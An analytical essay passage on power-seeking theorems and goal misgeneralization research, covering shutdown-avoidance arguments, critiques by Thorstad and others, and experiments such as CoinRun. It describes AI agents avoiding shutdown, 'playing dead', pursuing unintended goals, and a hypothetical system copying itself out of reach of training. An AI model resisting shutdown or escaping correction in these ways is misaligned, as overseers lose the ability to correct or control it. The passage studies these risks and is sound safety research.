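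Other swaps might work. Suppose the agent trains with rewards for keys and swords, learns to pursue whichever is worth more, and keeps doing so in the new building. Exchanging the two amounts in training could then change what it does there, including whether it needs to avoid the off switch. Whether this happens depends on how the network generalizes, which can't be derived from the theorem. One would have to show that the training reward controls behavior in the new building before using the theorem to count the settings that lead to the hub.

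### Ngo's objection and Turner's concession

In an online discussion, the AI researcher Richard Ngo responded to Turner's claim that most reward functions lead to agents with strong instrumental goals. Ngo said this depends on how the agent develops. If an agent can already make long-term plans but has no goals yet, training it on a random reward function would probably give it strong instrumental goals. But a network that starts from random weights would probably get stuck in a local optimum and never form the concept of a goal.

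Ngo also argued that "thinking about optimal policies at all is misguided". The optimal policy for human reproductive fitness would probably involve being born with vast amounts of knowledge, so we cannot learn how people behave by studying that policy. Ngo compared an optimal policy stored in a table to a cheat sheet, which resembles skill only in very simple cases.

Turner defended the theorems as a simplified model, like a physicist's spherical cow. Turner argued that developers often use algorithms with convergence proofs, and that behavior is easier to analyze at the optimum than near it. In Turner's view, anyone who thinks a system would be dangerous at the optimum but safe in practice should have a good explanation of why. Turner added that an agent doesn't have to be optimal to notice that most goals are easier to achieve if it stays on. Similarly, Turner could predict that the chess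 champion Garry Kasparov wouldn't allow a checkmate in two moves, even without being able to predict how Kasparov would open the game.

Ngo was right that almost none of the convergence proofs cover the neural networks used in practice. The Kasparov argument is stronger because it assumes only a capable agent with goals, but Ngo's final objection was about where those goals come from. Instrumental convergence concerns what an agent does at test time to pursue goals it learned in training, and those goals may be distributed very differently from reward functions. For instance, neural networks might be good at learning to follow rules but bad at learning to plan toward outcomes. Turner agreed that this was important but treated it as a separate concern.

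Turner later added a note to the discussion, conceding that Ngo had been "very right" about optimal policies and that ignoring the point had made Turner's own work much less useful. Turner still thinks the theorems are informative about a utility function that the agent has internally and uses to plan over its own model of the world.

This narrower use supposes that a trained network contains a planner that predicts the outcomes of its options and scores them. The reward function in the theorem is then the planner's scoring rule, and the environment is the planner's model of its situation. The theorem can apply in a building the agent has never seen, provided the model has the right symmetries. Convergence to an optimum is neither necessary nor sufficient for a network to contain such a planner. The first line of the argument from convergence, that more training brings a policy to the optimum,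 is therefore irrelevant here. Applying the theorem instead requires evidence that the planner exists and some idea of which scoring rules training tends to produce.

### From counting to likelihood

The most detailed philosophical critique of the theorems targets that second requirement. In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) asks what we could learn about an agent from a majority of permutations. If the majority describes one agent's uncertainty about its reward, the permutations don't affect its decision, because the agent maximizes expected reward under the beliefs it has, not permuted versions of them. If the majority instead describes how easily the agent could have ended up with other values, someone has to show that human designers and training environments could easily have produced the permuted values, and the theorem doesn't show this.

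Thorstad illustrates the gap with someone who can help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most permutations of the true moral values would favor one of the three harmful acts, by the same three-to-one ratio as in the hub example. But a reasonably decent person is unlikely to harm her just because there are more ways to harm her than to help her. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad adds that the model of Turner and colleagues doesn't include value learning or a training environment, which makes it hard to assess how easily an agent's values could have been different.

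The *Dreamland* problem challenges the count itself by replacing the single Off state with a closed network of harmless states, such as counting different sheep. The agent can move freely among these states but can never leave the network. If Dreamland has nine states and the hub still leads to three, then for a farsighted agent three quarters of reward permutations favor Dreamland. Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If agents really would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy fix for shutdown avoidance. If a sophisticated agent would instead value the nine states alike because they are so similar, then values don't vary freely across states, and the original count against Off also loses its force. The second option seems right to me only in the sense that matters for prediction, which is that the number of states a modeler draws shouldn't affect what a trained agent does.

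Thorstad's remaining objections concern whether power-seeking, as the theorems define it, would lead to catastrophe. An agent that seeks power in this sense puts itself in a better position to achieve its goals, whatever they are, and an agent that most wants to be off can do that by shutting down. Turner and colleagues conjecture that farsighted optimal agents would also accumulate resources at the expense of others, but Thorstad replies that this needs a separate argument. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who points out that disempowering humans might even reduce an agent's options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with.

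Thorstad also objects that the theorems describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity but with no moral understanding, although existing AI systems reproduce many human moral judgments. This objection is weaker, because a system can correctly predict that people would condemn an outcome and still score that outcome highly. Its moral knowledge doesn't determine what it will pursue. Thorstad accepts that understanding and motivation are different, but asks defenders of the argument to show that the moral motivation would be missing.

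The best reply is Tarsney's (2025) *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, which rebuilds the case without reinforcement learning. Tarsney's agents face a tree of choices and chance events and maximize the expected utility of the final outcome. Their utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utilities, and gives zero probability to functions that value every outcome equally. Tarsney excludes those constant functions because a system with one would have no goals and would hardly count as an agent.

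In Tarsney's simplest sense, one option gives more power than another if it makes available every probability distribution over outcomes that the other does, and some more. A random agent is then strictly more likely to choose the first option. If that option extends the other's possibilities in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1 and will accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to get it.

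This partly answers the Dreamland problem. If an agent that stays on could, by doing nothing, bring about whatever would have happened after its shutdown, then staying on includes all the possibilities of shutting down, however many states the modeler uses to represent being off. The assumption is an idealization, as Tarsney says, and it fails for an agent that cares about being off for its own sake if staying on means it can never shut down. The hub example has that structure, so it still depends on counting.

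Tarsney also proves that power can't rank every pair of options. For example, an agent with four possible outcomes might have two options. One lets it eliminate an outcome of its choice, leaving the other three with a probability of 1/3 each. The other lets it raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 prefers the first option, which has an expected utility of 1 against 5/6. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 prefers the second, which has an expected utility of 1/2 against 1/3. Which choice is more likely depends on how common each kind of agent is, and treating all outcomes alike doesn't determine that.

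The ranking problem matters less when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with nearly any goal would find such power attractive, unless it already expects a very good outcome or seeking power has serious downsides. Tarsney thinks the theorems may predict relatively little in a world where many agents limit one another's power.

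Tarsney's results repair much of the mathematics that Thorstad criticizes, but they don't show how likely real AI agents are to seek power. Tarsney does not argue that the goals of real agents are random or close to it, and allows that training might predictably make the agents averse to seeking power. A more realistic analysis would count only the goals that training could have produced, as Krakovna and Kramar try to do when they extend the theorems to trained agents.

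## Goals that fit the same training record

Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider only the goals that fit the agent's behavior in training. They prove that in a certain kind of new situation, most of those goals would still lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

### Which goals count

Krakovna and Kramar divide the states of an MDP into those the agent visited during training and those it didn't. They assume that the agent learns a goal, which for simplicity they treat as a reward function that assigns one number to each state. This function may differ from the one the designers used. A goal is *training-compatible* if, in every state visited during training, the trained agent takes the best action under that goal.

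In the corridor, the trained robot carries the can to the bin by the quickest route. This behavior fits a goal that assigns a reward of 1 when a can lands in the bin. It also fits a goal that assigns a reward of 1 when anything trips the sensor, because only cans tripped it in training. Both goals still fit, whatever rewards they assign to the rooms of an office building that has no connection to the corridor.

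The agent then enters a state it never visited in training, in what Krakovna and Kramar call the *shutdown setting*. One action is certain to switch it off, and the others lead elsewhere. No reward is negative, and the agent can't reach any training state from this one. The agent receives the reward for being off only once, because shutdown ends the episode, whereas in the model of Turner and colleagues it keeps receiving that reward every turn.

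### Swapping two rewards

The proof compares shutdown with a state that the agent can keep revisiting, such as a room where it can stay. Call this state A. Its *discounted visit count*, V, adds up the agent's visits to A, with later visits counting for less:

V = expected sum of γᵗ⁻¹ over all steps t at which the agent is in A

If the agent first reaches A at step 5 and stays there forever, V is γ⁴ + γ⁵ + …, which equals γ⁴/(1 − γ). V is about 6.6 when γ is 0.9 and 0.125 when γ is 0.5, and it exceeds 1 once γ is above about 0.72.

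Suppose that γ is 0.9 and the agent has learned a goal for which shutdown is optimal, such as one where Off gives a reward of 20, A gives 2 and everything else gives 0. Shutting down has a return of 20, while going to A and staying there has a return of about 13 (ignoring a factor of γ that depends on when the counting starts and affects both options alike). If the two rewards are swapped, shutting down has a return of 2 and going to A has a return of 131, so the agent should avoid shutdown. The same is true of any goal that favors shutdown. If Off's reward is at least 6.6 times A's, then Off has the higher reward, and moving that reward to A lets the agent collect it repeatedly.

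The swap changes rewards only in states that training never visited, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal fits the training record as well as the old one.

The argument fails when γ is 0.5. If the reward is 1 at Off and 5 at A, shutting down is better because A is so far away that going there has a return of only 0.625. Swapping the rewards makes shutting down better by a wider margin, since Off then gives 5 and going to A has a return of only 0.125.

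If n different states have a visit count above 1, each goal that favors shutdown has n partners that avoid it, and no two shutdown-favoring goals share a partner. The retargetability theorem of Turner and Tadepalli then implies that at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals avoid shutdown. This fraction is 75% when n is 3 and 99% when n is 99. As γ approaches 1, V grows without limit for any state the agent can keep revisiting, so every such state eventually counts toward n.

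The fraction is only a minimum. In the earlier example of the hub with three exits, 540 of the 720 reward functions favored the hub when Off gave its reward every turn. If Off gives it only once, all 720 do. To favor shutdown, a reward function would have to give Off at least nine times the largest reward among A, B and C, which is impossible when the rewards are the numbers 0 to 5 in some order.

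The result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that Off gives reward only once. That assumption suits a goal about what happens to the agent while it is running, but many goals are about the world, and a tidy office can stay tidy after the robot is off. If Off gives reward every turn, its visit count at γ = 0.9 is 10, compared with 6.6 for the room that takes five steps to reach. A goal that assigns 4 to Off and 5 to the room then favors shutdown both before and after the swap. The delay stops mattering only as γ approaches 1, which the earlier theorem of Turner and colleagues covers.

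### Acting on the goal in a new place

Krakovna and Kramar describe the learning algorithm as one that produces an optimal policy on the training data. Their proof also assumes that the policy chooses optimally in the new state, as judged by the learned goal. This is premise 2a with a learned goal in place of the training reward. *The Veto Variable* describes their paper as moving the idealization "from optimality to training-compatibility", but the proof relies on both.

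Exact optimality matters little here. In the example, going to A after the swap has a return of 131 and shutting down has a return of 2, so an agent that could collect only a fiftieth of A's return would still do better by staying on. The larger assumption is that the agent has a goal and keeps pursuing it in unfamiliar surroundings. A robot might instead have learned only to step right until it reaches a bin. Its behavior in the corridor would be optimal for many reward functions, but in an office building it would step right until it hit a wall, whatever was to its left.

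The assumption that the agent can't return to its training states is stronger than necessary. Since no reward is negative, being able to return to them can only make staying on more attractive, and the swap still works for any new state that the agent can keep revisiting.

The proof does need the opposite condition, that the agent must have been unable to reach the new states from its training states. Krakovna and Kramar don't list this condition. Suppose a robot spent its training in a charging dock, and its learned goal gives a reward of 1 for each turn there. An unlocked door leads from the dock to a hallway, where the robot could either switch itself off or enter room A. With γ at 0.9, staying in the dock has a return of 10. If Off gives a reward of 5 once, and the hallway and A give 0, leaving to switch off has a return of 4.5. Staying is optimal, so this goal is compatible with the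 robot's behavior. But after the swap, A gives a reward of 5 on every turn, and leaving has a return of 45. A robot acting optimally for that goal would have left the dock during training, so the swapped goal doesn't fit the record.

The problem disappears if the two sets of states don't overlap, as when an agent trains in a simulator and works in a building. One could also loosen the definition, so that a goal is compatible if the agent did the best it could with the options it knew about. A robot that never discovered the door could have any goal about the rooms behind it. But if a capable agent knew about the door and didn't go through it, its behavior is some evidence about its goals, even though it never visited those rooms.

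### When staying on has a cost

The restriction to nonnegative rewards excludes some ordinary goals, such as one that gives a reward of −1 for every turn until the episode ends. In the corridor, the only way to end the episode is to put the can in the bin, so the quickest route is optimal, with a return of about −4.1, compared with about −5.2 for a policy that wastes two steps. This goal therefore fits the robot's training record exactly as well as the goal of getting cans into bins. But if robots with these two goals were each given an off switch, the one penalized for each turn should press it immediately, for a return of 0.

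The swap argument fails for goals like this. If Off gives a reward of −1 and A gives −2, the agent prefers one small loss to a long series of larger ones. After the swap, it still shuts down, because shutting down means a single loss of 2 and going to A means losses worth 6.6. Adding a constant to make every reward positive doesn't help. In an environment that never ends, the constant would leave the optimal policy unchanged, but here it adds reward for each extra turn before shutdown, which changes how shutting down compares with going to A.

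Designers often give an agent a small penalty per step to make it work quickly. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for each can it bins and can bin one every ten steps. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, this work has a return of about 0.59. A penalty of 0.05 per step subtracts 0.5, so the robot should continue, but a penalty of 0.1 subtracts 1, so it should switch itself off if it can do so without penalty.

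Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024), in *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, describe an earlier model in which every reward is negative except the one for "death", which is zero, so an optimal agent that knows its environment goes straight to its death. They add that such an agent is fairly safe but not very useful. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, nevertheless propose building AIs whose only final goal is to be shut down, and argue that reinforcement learning could produce them. They think they can answer the worry that such an AI would manipulate people into switching it off.

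Negative rewards alone don't make shutdown likely. Suppose that in the hub example each state's reward is an independent random number between −1 and 1, and Off gives its reward once. Shutdown is then optimal for only about 13% of goals, because staying on is better if any of the three rooms has a positive reward. With more rooms, the percentage falls further. A penalty per step, by contrast, lowers every room's reward, and if it is large enough, adding rooms doesn't make shutdown less likely. The result therefore depends more on whether rewards vary independently from state to state than on whether they can be negative.

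### Equally likely goals and equally likely tables

Krakovna and Kramar turn a count of goals into a probability by assuming that training picks a goal uniformly at random from the compatible set. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, notes that this assumption needs refining because there are infinitely many reward functions. One remedy is to set a maximum reward and round all rewards to a fixed number of decimal places.

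A more basic difficulty is that one could apply the uniform distribution to lookup tables instead of goals. Each table keeps the right action for every training state and assigns a random action to each new state. These tables fit the training record just as well, but they predict very different behavior. At the choice between Off and the hub, half of the tables choose Off. If an agent following a random table passes through 20 new states, and in each of them one of four actions presses the off switch, it has only about a 0.3% chance of getting through all 20 without pressing it. It might also pick up a can in one room and drop it for no reason in the next. A random goal produces coherent behavior only because the agent is assumed to optimize it.

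Being ignorant about the new states gives us no reason to prefer one of these draws over the other. Even among draws over goals or desires, the result depends on how the draw is made. *The Veto Variable* cites Gallow's conclusion that if an agent's desires are random, we should give at most even odds that its choices will promote its survival, which is far below 99%.

The pendulum networks' success from unseen starting states shows that trained networks are not random tables. It is also evidence against a uniform draw over goals, in which the reward for one state is unrelated to the reward for a very similar one.

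Thorstad makes this objection with an example. You come across someone's pet albino snake, unattended, and have never been in this situation before. You could walk away, steal the snake, kill it or use it to scare children. You have learned from other situations that stealing and cruelty are wrong, so the number of bad options hardly matters, as in the earlier example of the old lady. Under the uniform assumption, an artificial agent would be no more likely to learn a goal that favors walking away than one that favors theft, however much experience it had with other people's goats and with garden snakes. Thorstad argues that current systems instead learn what snakes and theft are and apply those concepts to new cases. In the same way, an agent might work out in an unfamiliar state that it should honor a request to shut down.

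Thorstad is right about the uniform draw, because a network that learned about each state separately would also do badly on ordinary new cases, which modern networks often handle well. The snake example's implications for shutdown are less clear. The example assumes extensive relevant experience with correct feedback, but Thorstad grants that current training may include little experience of shutdown requests and agrees that adding more could improve safety.

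The agent could also generalize from the same experience in a second way. Suppose that whenever it could have stolen something in training, someone was watching and always punished theft. "Don't steal" and "don't get caught stealing" then fit the record equally well. Both use concepts that a capable network would have, and neither treats albino snakes as a special case. They imply different behavior toward this snake because nobody is watching it. A network's inductive bias can rule out the arbitrary goals, which are the vast majority of compatible goals, and still leave goals of both kinds. Similarly, if nobody asked the agent to stop in training, "finish the task" and "finish the task unless someone asks you to stop" fit the record equally well.

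The uniform draw is also more than the conclusion requires. Suppose that training makes each shutdown-avoiding goal at least w times as likely as the shutdown-favoring goal it is paired with. Then

probability of a goal that favors shutdown ≤ 1 / (1 + nw)

A uniform draw corresponds to w = 1. With 99 partners and w = 0.1, the probability of shutdown is at most about 9%, so the agent would probably avoid shutdown even though training favored each shutdown goal ten to one over its partners. With w = 0.001, the limit rises to 91%, which rules out very little.

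Finding more partners does not always help, because the Dreamland problem applies here too. Dividing one room into a hundred almost identical states adds partners that a network would hardly ever learn, so w falls as n rises. The theorem does not provide an estimate of w, which depends on the network, the training tasks and what the agent learned before reinforcement learning began.

### How far a record can constrain new choices

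We can sometimes tell from an agent's training record that it won't take a particular action in new conditions. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out when this is possible for an agent whose goal we know but whose beliefs we don't. They assume that the agent acts on a causal model of the world that correctly predicts the effects of its actions in training.

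In one example from Bellot and colleagues, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, and blood pressure also affects the outcome. Suppose the AI then has to treat patients who take a second drug that fixes their blood pressure at one level. The researchers construct two causal models that agree on every statistic from training. In one, the first treatment succeeds for 20% of these new patients and the second for 80%. In the other, the first succeeds for 80% and the second for 40%. The AI has the same goal and training data in both cases, but the best choice depends on which model it has learned.

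Their theorem gives the exact condition for ruling out a treatment. In this example, the second treatment is better in every model that fits if two proportions add up to more than 1: the proportion of training patients on the second treatment who had the relevant blood pressure and did well, and the proportion on the first treatment who had it and did badly. Here the proportions are 0.4 and 0.2, so the first treatment can't be ruled out. If they were 0.8 and 0.7, the second treatment would be better by at least 0.5, and we could be sure that the AI wouldn't choose the first. If that blood pressure never occurred in training, both proportions are zero and neither treatment can be ruled out.

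The shutdown setting is an extreme case of this kind because the old and new states don't overlap. Gunter and colleagues look at the other extreme, asking whether an agent that doesn't resist shutdown in one environment will also accept it in a very similar one.

Their first result concerns nearly optimal agents with a known reward function. Suppose that in the original environment, every policy whose return is within ε of the best reaches shutdown in at most N steps on average. Then in any sufficiently similar environment, every policy whose return is within ε/2 of the best reaches shutdown in at most N + 1 steps on average. Two environments are similar in this sense if each state in one has a close counterpart in the other. Close counterparts have nearly the same rewards, and each action leads from them, with nearly the same probabilities, to states that are also close counterparts.

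The result has one important exception, which Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead". Suppose that every action that used to lead to Off now leads to a state that looks almost the same. In that state the agent does nothing, but each turn it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning to a rewarding state. This is a tiny change by the similarity measure above, but an optimal agent now never shuts down. It stays still for about a thousand turns on average and then carries on as before. The theorem therefore requires that no other state resemble Off too closely.

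Like Krakovna and Kramar's proof, this result assumes that the agent is nearly optimal in the new environment. It also assumes that we know what the agent is optimizing, and Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that the result doesn't deal with goal misgeneralization.

Their second result requires no goal. It applies to a fixed policy whose action probabilities change only gradually as its inputs change, for example a language model after training. They represent each input by the network's internal activations and prove that a small enough change lowers the probability of eventually shutting down by at most B times the size of the change. If there is a single shutdown state,

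B = 1/(1 − λ) × [1 + 1/(1 − λ)]

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that is larger for agents that take longer to shut down. B is 110 when λ is 0.9 and 10,100 when λ is 0.99. In the second case, a change of size 0.0001 would already make the bound useless, since it would allow the probability to fall from 1 to 0.

Gunter and colleagues say that their bounds may be too weak for realistic changes. They add that an agent can resist for a long time and still shut down eventually, and that more capable models are better at telling tests from deployment, which moves test and deployment inputs further apart in the network's activations. Still, theirs is one of the few guarantees about deployment that doesn't rely on premise 2a. It covers the policy itself, whatever goal (if any) lies behind it, as long as the new inputs are close enough to the tested ones.

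### Possible, probable and predictive

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, avoid the question of probabilities. They call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. This is stricter than training-compatibility. For example, a constant reward function is compatible with any behavior because it makes every policy optimal, but no environment is ambiguous between it and a goal that makes only some policies optimal there. The corridor robot's two goals, getting the can into the bin and ending the episode quickly, meet the stricter condition.

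Their lemma concerns two goals that fit the same training record but diverge badly in some other environment, where every policy that is best for the unintended goal does very poorly on the intended one. If the training method may produce any agent that is optimal in training, then it may produce one that competently pursues the unintended goal in the new environment. This follows almost directly from the definitions. "May" means only that the outcome is possible, so the lemma would hold even if the unintended goal appeared once in a billion training runs. The lemma also doesn't apply to a method whose inductive bias reliably picks the intended goal, because such a method can't produce every agent that is optimal in training.

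The lemma is more useful as a guide to what feedback can achieve. In one example from Friedl and colleagues, an AI learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code is correct, and its behavior will differ only on bugs too subtle for the engineer to find. More correct labels of the same kind won't separate the two goals. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the engineer's mistakes in training follow a learnable pattern, every fully capable agent predicts the engineer's verdict, including the mistakes, rather than whether the code is correct.

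Krakovna and Kramar want to show that avoiding shutdown is likely, not just possible. Their title refers to a test that Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, proposed for any definition of an AI system's "objective". A definition is *probable* if there is a good argument that the systems we build will have an objective in that sense. It is *predictive* if knowing a system's objective and its behavior in training lets us predict significant parts of its behavior in new situations. Shah objects that arguments for AI risk need a definition with both properties, but the usual definitions have only one.

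If we define a reinforcement learning system's objective as its training reward function, the definition is probable, because every such system has one. It isn't predictive, because systems often break down or pursue something else in new situations. Defining the objective as a simple goal that explains the system's behavior everywhere would be predictive, but Shah sees no strong argument that deep learning must produce such a goal. Shah considers training-compatible goals probable but not predictive. A well-trained system will usually have one, in the sense that some reward function explains its behavior in training, but a great many reward functions do so, and they imply different behavior outside training.

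Krakovna gave a reasonable answer to this last point in an online exchange with Turner. Krakovna agreed that the set of compatible goals doesn't tell us in general how a network will behave in new situations. But we can still predict power-seeking if most of the goals in the set lead to it, much as we can predict that a stranger will want to keep their wallet without knowing what they plan to buy. Turner accepted that the conclusion follows from the assumptions but said they are unlikely to hold, because Turner doesn't expect real networks to learn a reward function and maximize it.

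Turner has the stronger argument about the theorem. Assuming that goals are drawn uniformly makes it possible to predict behavior from the goals compatible with training, but this is also the assumption with the least evidence. Researchers can at least test it by training an agent where two goals earn the same reward, then putting it in a situation where they conflict and seeing which one it follows.

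## Experiments with agents whose training goal was ambiguous

When two goals that earned the same reward in training come into conflict, an agent might flounder, act in a way that no goal explains, or competently pursue one of the two. Researchers have tested this on small game-playing agents since at least 2021. Many of the agents competently pursued a goal, though often not the one their designers intended.

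### A coin at the end of every level

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used it in the first demonstrations of the problem, in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent received a reward of 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. A program generated 100,000 training levels, all with the coin at the far right, next to a wall. After 200 million steps of training with PPO, the agent reached the coin reliably. When the researchers then put the coin in random places, the agent still cleared the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

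"Get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" are both training-compatible goals here. A policy that ignores coins can therefore be exactly optimal on the training distribution, and more training of the same kind would not push it toward seeking coins.

Langosco and colleagues count a CoinRun run as a failure of capability if the agent dies or gets stuck, and as a failure of goal if the agent reaches the end of the level but misses the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind, adds the condition that the agent must be capable of achieving the intended goal. If the coin is on a ledge too high for the agent to reach, we can't infer anything about the agent's goal from its missing the coin.

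When an agent has learned the wrong goal, making it more capable can make the failure worse. In CoinRun, an agent that jumps better dies less often and so runs past more coins. Ngo and colleagues similarly argue that if a policy plans with a model of the world but scores outcomes in a biased way, a more accurate model lets it pursue the wrong goal more competently.

Competence is easy to recognize in CoinRun, but Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test that compares two explanations of an agent's path. The first is that the agent was pursuing a goal, and the test averages the path's probability over all possible goals. The second is that the agent was a device following a fixed rule, such as "turn left at a wall", and the test averages the path's probability over all such rules. If the path is more probable under the first explanation and the reward is low, the behavior counts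 as a failure of goal rather than of competence.

The researchers tried this on a 20-by-20 grid where the goal had always been on the same square and was then moved. For paths that led straight to the old square, the test gave a 99.99% probability that they came from an agent with a goal. For paths that wandered at random until they hit a memorized route, it gave about 7%. However, a script, not a trained network, generated these paths. The calculation is too large for a game like CoinRun, so the claim that the agent there has a goal is based on watching it play.

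Watching the agent play ordinary levels doesn't reveal exactly which goal it has, because "move right" and "get to the wall" lead to the same behavior in most of them. To separate the two goals, the researchers examined both parts that PPO trains, an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which estimates the return from each state. In 950 images from different stages of levels, the critic's estimates were much higher at the end of a level, and whether a coin was visible made no discernible difference. The researchers then made the end wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept going right, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall. The actor had therefore learned to move right, even though the critic had learned to value the wall.

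This is a small reason for caution about applying the power-seeking theorems to a scoring rule inside the network, as Turner now suggests. The critic is the closest thing to a scoring rule in PPO, and its scores did not predict what the agent would do in a new place. But a trained actor chooses actions without using the critic, so a network that does plan with its scores might behave differently.

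Langosco and colleagues also found goal misgeneralization in other games. After training in mazes where the cheese was always in the upper right corner, a mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. Another agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. This is a failure only if the designers wanted the agent to pursue lines rather than yellow things, and the training reward was consistent with both goals.

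In the game Keys and Chests, an agent collects keys and uses up one key for each chest it opens. Only opening a chest earns a reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in the on-screen display of its inventory.

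### How many unambiguous levels training needs

The obvious remedy is to include training levels in which the two goals conflict. Langosco and colleagues tried this in CoinRun by placing the coin at random in some training levels. Randomizing its position in just 2% of the levels, or about 2,000, greatly reduced how often the agent ran past the coin, and larger shares reduced it further. Even with no such levels, the agent missed the coin less often than it would have if the coin had been invisible, so the coin must have influenced it somewhat.

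The mouse was harder to correct. The researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around the corner and gradually enlarged that region. The mouse got better at finding cheese elsewhere in the maze, but it kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going to the corner no longer always earned the reward.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studied much rarer conflicts in three maze games. In the first, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner; in the second, it is nearly always on a dish; and the third is a version of Keys and Chests. The share of training levels in which the goals conflict ranged from 0.001% to 10%. With ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels, agents in the corner game and in Keys and Chests kept pursuing the unintended goal until this share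 reached about 10%, while agents in the dish game stopped pursuing it at 1%.

The original CoinRun agent trained only on levels with the coin at the end, so an optimal policy could ignore the coin. These agents trained on some levels where the cheese was not in its usual place. If even one level in 100,000 is like this, every exactly optimal policy goes to the cheese in that level. With a share of 1%, a run of 200 million steps includes roughly two million steps in such levels. The agents had therefore trained on the relevant states, but their policies were still not optimal.

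Training stopped only slightly short of the optimum. If returns lie between 0 and 1, ignoring the cheese in 1% of levels lowers the average return by at most 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if training can end anywhere within ε of the optimum, and the goals conflict in at most a fraction ε of the levels, then training can produce a policy that is optimal for the unintended goal in deployment. Like the lemma of Friedl and colleagues, this theorem establishes only that the outcome is possible, but the experiments show that it also happens in practice.

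The proposed remedy is to train for *minimax expected regret*. A policy's *regret* in a level is the best possible return there minus the return the policy gets. An adversary chooses levels where the policy's regret is high, and the policy trains on those. Suppose the best possible return in a maze is 0.8 and the mouse goes to the empty corner for a return of 0. Its regret is 0.8, so the adversary keeps choosing such mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

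In theory, this works no matter how rare those mazes are in the original mixture. If the policy can observe the whole level, a single policy can be optimal in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is at most ε is therefore within ε of the optimum on any mixture of the levels.

In practice, the adversary has to find high-regret levels. The simpler of two methods stores these levels and replays them, and the more advanced one also makes random edits to them. Both methods calculate regret, which requires the best possible return on a level. The researchers either estimated this from the best return the agent had ever achieved on that level or calculated it exactly with an algorithm that solves the maze.

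In the corner game, every version of the remedy worked when 1% of levels had a conflict, whereas ordinary training needed 10%. The editing method with exact regret worked in all three games at every share above zero, down to 1 in 100,000. With estimated regret, it did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. In levels with many keys and few chests, an agent rarely gets a high return by chance, so its best past result is a poor estimate of the highest possible return. The biased estimates led the adversary to the wrong levels. When the training levels contained no conflicts, the remedy worked only if the random edits could create one.

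The guarantee covers only levels that the adversary can generate and that the reward function scores correctly. If the designer never thought of putting an off switch in the maze, for example, the guarantee doesn't cover levels that contain one.

### Agents that keep learning

All of these experiments stop training before testing the agent. An agent that kept learning might correct its goal, but it may do damage first. *Goal Misgeneralization* includes an example, a game called Tree Gridworld in which learning never stops. The agent earns rewards by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing. The best long-run strategy always leaves seven or eight alive. At first the agent learned to chop as fast as it could, and it drove the trees to extinction. They eventually grew back, and with more experience the agent learned to chop only when more than six remained.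 If a small change to the game had made extinction permanent, the agent could never have recovered.

The researchers conclude that continual learning doesn't remove the distinction between training and deployment. Whenever a system acts, its experience so far is its training and the current situation is the test. If its goal generalizes badly, it may do something that prevents later correction. For example, an advanced system might copy itself to a server where the training process can't change it.

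The argument is sound, but its importance depends on how many mistakes are irreversible. Continual learning eventually corrected the tree-chopping agent, which would have been impossible with a fixed policy.

Information about rewards also doesn't help unless the policy responds to it. *How undesired goals can arise with correct rewards* (Shah, Krakovna and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that learned to visit colored spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it and collected one penalty after another, even though it could observe the penalties.

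The same can happen without reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten examples of evaluating expressions such as x + y − 3. In each example, it had to ask for the values of two unknowns first. When an expression had no unknowns, Gopher still asked a question such as "What's 6?" before answering.

The researchers designed many of their examples to make an agent pursue the wrong goal, and some needed a lot of adjustment. In Monster Gridworld, an agent earns rewards for apples and needs shields against monsters. The researchers wanted it to keep collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Early agents ran away from the monsters instead of picking up shields, so the researchers made the monsters faster. They also tested whether a language model that had summarized news articles would invent facts when it summarized essays. It sometimes did, but its behavior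 seemed merely odd, and they left the experiment out of the paper. We therefore can't use published examples to estimate how often agents fail in this way, and Shah and colleagues call for research on how likely it is in practice.

### Predicting the goal from the training

One guess is that training tends to produce the simplest goal that fits. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization*, a forum post, argues that a simpler goal fixes fewer of a network's weights, so more combinations of weights produce it and training is more likely to find one of them. "Go to the end of the level" seems simpler than "pick up the coin and go to the end". But to predict anything this way, we need to know what counts as simple for a particular network.

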